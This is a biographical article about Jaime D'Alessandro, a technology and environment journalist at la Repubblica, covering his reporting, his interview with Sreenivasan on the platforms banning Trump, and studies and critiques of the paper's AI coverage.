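# Jaime D'Alessandro, technology journalist at la Repubblica

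## Career at la Repubblica, from video games to technology

Jaime D'Alessandro is a journalist who has written about technology and the environment for la Repubblica, an Italian national daily. D'Alessandro's byline in the paper goes back at least to March 2019, and the earliest dated article found is about space. A short search found no articles by D'Alessandro on video games, and no staff page, biography or interview showing when D'Alessandro joined the paper or which posts followed.

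GEDI, which published la Repubblica in those years, also ran specialist sites. Green&Blue covers climate, biodiversity, energy and mobility. Italian Tech, which GEDI launched for la Repubblica and the Turin daily La Stampa, covers technology and innovation. Riccardo Luna was an early editor in chief of Italian Tech. Contributors could work for several of these outlets. *Andrea Frollà*, a profile of another journalist by the trade fair SMAU, lists both sites alongside Repubblica.it and the business supplement Affari&Finanza. Whether D'Alessandro had any role at Italian Tech is unconfirmed.

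The 2019 story is headlined "L'occhio italiano che vigilerà sulla salute della Terra" ("The Italian eye that will watch over the Earth's health"). A page of la Repubblica (2019) dated 25 March links to it, so it appeared on or shortly before that date. The "eye" is very probably PRISMA, the Italian Space Agency's Earth-observation satellite, which went into orbit on 22 March. A consortium led by OHB Italia and Leonardo built it. According to *La Terra vista da un satellite* (2019), it was the first European Earth-observation system with an innovative hyperspectral sensor. Such a sensor splits light into many narrow bands. Because materials reflect each band differently, scientists can work out from orbit the chemical and physical make-up of what lies below.

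D'Alessandro's reporting on digital culture includes a telephone interview with the technology expert Sreenath Sreenivasan, which la Repubblica published on 10 January 2021 as *Dovranno oscurare anche le dittature Questa sarà la vera sfida*. Four days earlier, supporters of Donald Trump had stormed the US Capitol, and Twitter and Facebook had then shut Trump out. Sreenivasan had run digital strategy for the Metropolitan Museum, Columbia University and the city of New York, and was teaching at Stony Brook at the time of the interview.

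Sreenivasan thought the break with Trump was inevitable and worried more about what would follow. Now that Twitter and Facebook had silenced one president, Sreenivasan expected that they would have to do the same in the rest of the world, where American companies lack the means to understand the balance of forces. The headline ("They will have to black out dictatorships too. This will be the real challenge") is sharper than the interview, in which Sreenivasan names no dictatorship.

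Asked whether the companies should have acted differently, Sreenivasan said that a politician is not an ordinary citizen and may fairly be treated differently, though not with total impunity. His main concern was sharing, because Trump could always go on television, but on Twitter and Facebook millions of people passed his words on. The previous October, Twitter had blocked the sharing of controversial messages from well-known people, a narrower measure than a ban because the messages stayed up. Sreenivasan thought Twitter should have started doing this four years earlier and kept going.

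D'Alessandro's prompts are short, and several are objections rather than questions. When he noted that some people invoke the First Amendment, Sreenivasan replied that it stops the government from limiting speech, whereas these platforms are private. D'Alessandro countered that they are now public services too. This is the best exchange in the piece, because the legal answer does not settle that objection. Sreenivasan agreed that the networks had become public and global, but said they answer to shareholders and belong neither to their users nor to any state. He called this a peculiar condition that must be reckoned with, and contrasted it with the decentralised internet of the early days. He did not say who should hold such companies to account.

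The next question was about the new rules under discussion in the United States and Europe. Sreenivasan said that Mark Zuckerberg himself had asked for rules, but that politicians and regulators knew too little and many were old. He did not expect the events at the Capitol to have a quick effect, though he was hopeful in the long run.

D'Alessandro's last question was about the idea that technology is a neutral tool, which Sreenivasan rejected. He said social media were the source of Trump's strength and of his presidency, and that scepticism about vaccines also came from the way the web amplifies certain messages. He added that when Ronald Reagan made seat belts compulsory in 1981, some Americans called it a threat to freedom, but few remember the quarrel because there were no social networks to multiply it. Sreenivasan had the history wrong. States passed the laws requiring drivers to buckle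 up, starting with New York in 1984, and in 1981 Reagan's administration rescinded a federal rule on automatic restraints. His broader point, that polarisation existed before social networks and they enlarge it, may still be right, but D'Alessandro did not challenge the example. The piece also quotes nobody from the companies and nobody opposed to the ban, and presents their case only through D'Alessandro's questions.

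Later in 2021 D'Alessandro was writing about the climate. The page for Marini's *Lo zoom dei satelliti sui Paesi per fare rispettare gli accordi* (2021), a Green&Blue article on satellites and climate agreements, links to a D'Alessandro piece of 20 September with a headline warning of up to three more months of heatwaves in Italian cities. D'Alessandro probably also wrote an article, published the same day, on *L'Atlante dell'invisibile*, a book of maps that show the climate crisis. A piece on artificial intelligence that recognises trees followed on 3 December. Like the 2019 satellite story, these last two articles concern technology used to observe the natural world.

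On 22 September la Repubblica (2021) ran an article that was also about cities and climate, though it is uncertain whether D'Alessandro wrote it. In it Donatella Spano, a research leader at the CMCC, Italy's climate change research centre, said that big cities produce 70 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions on barely 3 per cent of the land. She proposed measures including better public transport and drainage, more green space, and asphalt that absorbs less heat. Some Italian city governments had already begun to act, while others were still doing feasibility studies.

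La Repubblica now belongs to Gruppo Antenna, the company of the Greek magnate Theodore Kyriakou. In July 2026 the editor, Mario Orfeo, resigned to join a competitor, and the paper's journalists demanded an industrial plan and a new editor in a statement reprinted in Dagospia's *Il comitato del cdr di 'Repubblica' molla un paio di sganassoni* (2026). Stefano Cappellini was interim editor by 20 July, according to Iannaccone's *Il "governo tecnico" di Kyriakou* (2026). It is unconfirmed who has edited the paper since then and whether D'Alessandro still works there.

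## Coverage of artificial intelligence

D'Alessandro was writing about artificial intelligence (AI) by March 2019. *Intelligenza artificiale, due italiani tra i ricercatori premiati dall'European Research Council* (D'Alessandro, 2019), published that month, covered a round of grants from the European Research Council, which funds basic research for the European Union. The only other AI article known to carry D'Alessandro's byline is the December 2021 piece on software that recognises trees. Two articles are too few to show that D'Alessandro covered AI regularly, and no dated AI article by D'Alessandro is known from after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

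The gap may be due more to limited archives than to D'Alessandro. La Repubblica doesn't offer subscribers a full digital archive of its past print editions; they can read only the ten issues published before they signed up. To consult the 2024 issues for *La rappresentazione mediatica dell'IA in Italia*, Carrer and Chiusi (2026) had to read them in print at the Braidense library in Milan.

The ERC gave 540 million euros to 222 projects in its 2019 round, and D'Alessandro picked two in AI. One belonged to Fosca Giannotti of Italy's National Research Council, who works with the University of Pisa, and the other to Giuseppe De Giacomo of Sapienza University in Rome. D'Alessandro opens by placing both researchers among the greats of European AI. A summary under the headline gives the country rankings, led by Britain, Germany and France. Italy came sixth for funding, with 14 projects, and fourth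 for the number of winning researchers, including those who work abroad.

Sapienza Università di Roma's press review *Intelligenza artificiale, materia attiva e precursori sismici* (2019) opens with the university's release of 28 March, which announced three Sapienza winners together. One worked on AI, one on active matter (materials whose parts move under their own power, as swimming bacteria do) and one on the warning signs of earthquakes. The business daily Il Sole 24 Ore presented the news as a story about the Italians who had won. The review also lists a Repubblica.it story from 28 March, very probably D'Alessandro's, in which he or an editor chose to lead with AI.

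The article presents its subject as a national success in a European competition, and its headline and opening focus on the prizes and the league table. The research would also have supported an article about whether humans can understand and control what AI systems do, a central concern of AI safety. Giannotti's project, XAI, was about explaining the decisions of AI systems whose inner workings are opaque. De Giacomo's, WhiteMech, was about machines that can program themselves and still remain comprehensible to people.

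Four months earlier, on 9 November 2018, D'Alessandro had moderated a public discussion of AI and cars in Roncade, near Treviso. The venue was the campus of H-FARM, a company that backs start-ups and runs courses. H-FARM and la Repubblica had devised the event as the first in a series on technology and society. *Talks on tomorrow* (2018), a notice on the website of KDD Lab, the Pisa data-mining laboratory where Giannotti worked, gives the programme and introduces D'Alessandro as an expert in technology and digital culture.

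In the same notice, the organisers call AI the biggest change since the industrial revolution and promise that Audi will take the audience on a journey through the technologies that are changing mobility. This wording is not evidence of D'Alessandro's own opinion. The panellists were the director of Audi Italia, a solution director from IBM Italia and the sociologist Francesco Morace. Two of the three worked for companies with products to sell, so much depended on the moderator's questions. D'Alessandro did press Sreenivasan in the 2021 interview about Trump and social media, but we can't tell from a programme whether he also pressed the guests in Roncade.

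Almost nothing is known about D'Alessandro's own views on AI. In the known articles, D'Alessandro takes no position on the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, or on AI safety, and raises no recurring worries about jobs, energy use, copyright or false information. The closest thing to a position is D'Alessandro's objection to Sreenivasan that private platforms are now public services too. The objection concerns the power of large technology companies, and D'Alessandro may well think the same of companies that make AI, but the conversation was about social networks.

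By 2024 other journalists were covering AI for the group. Pier Luigi Pisa compiled a list of women in Italian AI for Italian Tech, *Le donne dell'intelligenza artificiale in Italia* (Pisa, 2024). Like D'Alessandro's ERC story, it presents the field through the Italians who work in it. Pisa also complained that The New York Times had named only men in its list of 12 people behind the modern AI movement. He wrote that AI has no face in theory, but in the real world it has the features of an adult male. He contrasted the newspaper's list with a 2020 World Economic Forum study, in which women made up 26 per cent of the AI workforce, and a Stanford survey that put their share of North American doctorates in computing and AI at 22 per cent over ten years.

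Pisa admitted that the list was incomplete and asked readers to suggest missing names. The same names were due to appear in a who's who of Italian AI, a print special from Italian Tech planned for 19 March. Much of the group's writing on AI therefore appeared on its specialist site and in supplements, outside the daily paper.

### La Repubblica's coverage as a whole

The only systematic study of how la Repubblica covers AI excludes supplements and articles published only online. Laura Carrer and Fabio Chiusi conducted it for the Hermes Center, an Italian digital rights group, with support from the Open Society Foundations. They read 563 articles published between 1 May and 15 August 2024 in the print editions of la Repubblica, Corriere della Sera, Il Sole 24 Ore and the conservative Il Giornale. They chose print because a story's page and size show how important an editor thinks it is, whereas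 websites change headlines and move articles around.

For each article, Carrer and Chiusi recorded the section, page, headline and byline, then wrote a short summary to identify the dominant frame, such as productivity, a threat to jobs, copyright or surveillance. They also noted which companies and institutions appeared and in what role, for example as drivers of innovation or targets of regulation. Their idea of framing came partly from the political scientist Robert Entman, who described it as making some aspects of reality more prominent in a text and so promoting a particular definition of the problem, its causes and perhaps its solution.

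The four samples are uneven in size. Carrer and Chiusi wanted to cover a whole year, but the archives made that impractical, so they capped the samples at 212 articles for the papers that wrote most about AI. Corriere della Sera reached 200 in two months, while Il Giornale had only 97 over a longer period. That leaves about 55 for la Repubblica from May to July, or fewer than 20 a month. The method may explain part of the difference, since Carrer and Chiusi searched la Repubblica by hand and warn that this makes it easier to miss articles. La Repubblica may also have been putting its AI stories elsewhere.

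The study found that all four newspapers covered AI from the point of view of business. They presented it as an unstoppable revolution to which companies had to adapt, and described firms from the viewpoint of the people who run them rather than those who work in them. They illustrated the benefits with named examples, often an Italian start-up, but the evidence was mostly the start-up's own claims. The risks they described were usually hypothetical and often philosophical, such as whether machines would come to dominate people or what would become of human creativity. The exception was copyright, which affects newspapers directly.

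La Repubblica came out better than its rivals, with coverage that Carrer and Chiusi found more consistently critical. Its articles treated AI more as a political choice than a technological destiny, and more as a source of conflict and power than of efficiency. Corriere della Sera and Il Giornale could describe AI both as an assistant that would never replace people and as a revolution that would involve replacing them. The Hermes Center campaigns on digital rights and Chiusi has written a critical book about Elon Musk, so neither had much reason to be lenient with a paper that flattered the industry. But they also favour this kind of criticism, and two other readers might have sorted the same articles differently.

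They still criticized la Repubblica and the other three papers for reporting few facts about how AI systems already in use were affecting people. None of the four described abuses and bias in systems used for national security. The coverage mostly quoted executives and other members of the elite, and never civil society groups or people harmed by AI. The Roncade panel of company directors and D'Alessandro's ERC article about prize-winning scientists both fit that pattern in a small way, though an article about research prizes will naturally focus on the winners.

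Carrer and Chiusi were also struck by how little the newspapers explained the AI Act. Journalists and their guests kept calling for "rules" as though Europe had none, and when they mentioned the law, they mostly described it as red tape or an obstacle to innovators. The finding is fair, since the law's final approval in May 2024 was an obvious occasion to explain it. But the study wrongly describes the whole period as following the law's entry into force, which came on 1 August, the day after the la Repubblica sample ended. Newspapers are likely to publish fewer articles about how a law works in practice before it begins to apply.

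It is doubtful how much of this applies to D'Alessandro. The ERC story ran on Repubblica.it, and the tree article is part of D'Alessandro's environmental reporting of 2021. A study of the print edition would include little work by a reporter who still wrote mainly for the web or for supplements in 2024. Carrer and Chiusi also draw their conclusions by newspaper, not by journalist.

### The "house organ" charge

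An article in Terzogiornale, an Italian site of left-wing commentary, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It appears to date from about autumn 2023, since it mentions the Hollywood labour dispute and Google's Bard chatbot. The author acknowledged that la Repubblica defends civil rights and opposes the populist right, but argued that in its technology coverage it had become a "house organ" of Silicon Valley's monopolies. The author traced this pattern back to the 1970s, when L'Espresso, the weekly from which la Repubblica grew, was open to the whole left in politics while the governor of the Bank of Italy wrote for its economics pages under a pseudonym.

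Terzogiornale's criticism centres on Italian Tech Week, a series of talks in Turin organised by GEDI. The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Chesky of Airbnb. According to Terzogiornale, they praised their own kind of innovation unchallenged, at a time when American authorities were accusing big technology companies of abusing their market power and Europe was passing laws to restrain them. Terzogiornale found it odd that a newspaper which had risked its survival opposing the media power of Silvio Berlusconi, also a successful businessman, was now praising the people who own people's data.

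The author thinks the Turin event reduced the debate on AI to a contest between humans and machines, which suited the companies. When people worry about machines taking over, an executive can reassure them that there is a programmer behind every algorithm, and nobody asks who owns it. The author sees the real conflict as one between the few groups that do the calculating and the many people whose lives they calculate. The proposed remedy is to make algorithms subject to negotiation, as the Hollywood unions were trying to do, and to bring data under social control. The author had also lost patience with journalists and others who spent their time giving ChatGPT trivial tests.

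Carrer and Chiusi noticed something similar in their 2024 sample, where the risks of AI tended to appear as grand questions about humanity and machines. They also agree with Terzogiornale that the powerful do most of the talking. They disagree about la Repubblica, and the Hermes study has much better evidence on this point. The Terzogiornale author quotes no article from the newspaper and names none of its reporters. The argument rests on a conference, and a publisher can hold a flattering conference while its newspaper prints critical articles. But the Hermes study does not refute the charge, since it covers a later period and omits the Italian Tech supplements, where the conference's influence would be most likely to appear. The charge has even less support in D'Alessandro's case. The Roncade panel of 2018 was the same type of event on a much smaller scale, and nothing shows that D'Alessandro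 took part in the Turin conference.

GEDI's dealings with technology companies only partly fit the charge. In July 2024 the Italian communications regulator, AGCOM, ruled that Microsoft owed GEDI about $791,000 for showing its content on the search engine Bing. La Repubblica's publisher was plainly willing to quarrel with Microsoft over money, whatever the newspaper was printing about the company. By contrast, in September 2024 GEDI and OpenAI announced a partnership to bring the group's Italian-language journalism into ChatGPT, with links to the original articles. Two months later Italy's data protection authority warned GEDI that sharing its archives, which are full of personal information, could break European privacy law. The partnership gave GEDI a commercial interest in a company that its journalists had to cover, which readers could reasonably want to know. There is no evidence that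 it affected anything D'Alessandro wrote, and it cannot have affected the two known AI articles, which were published years earlier.
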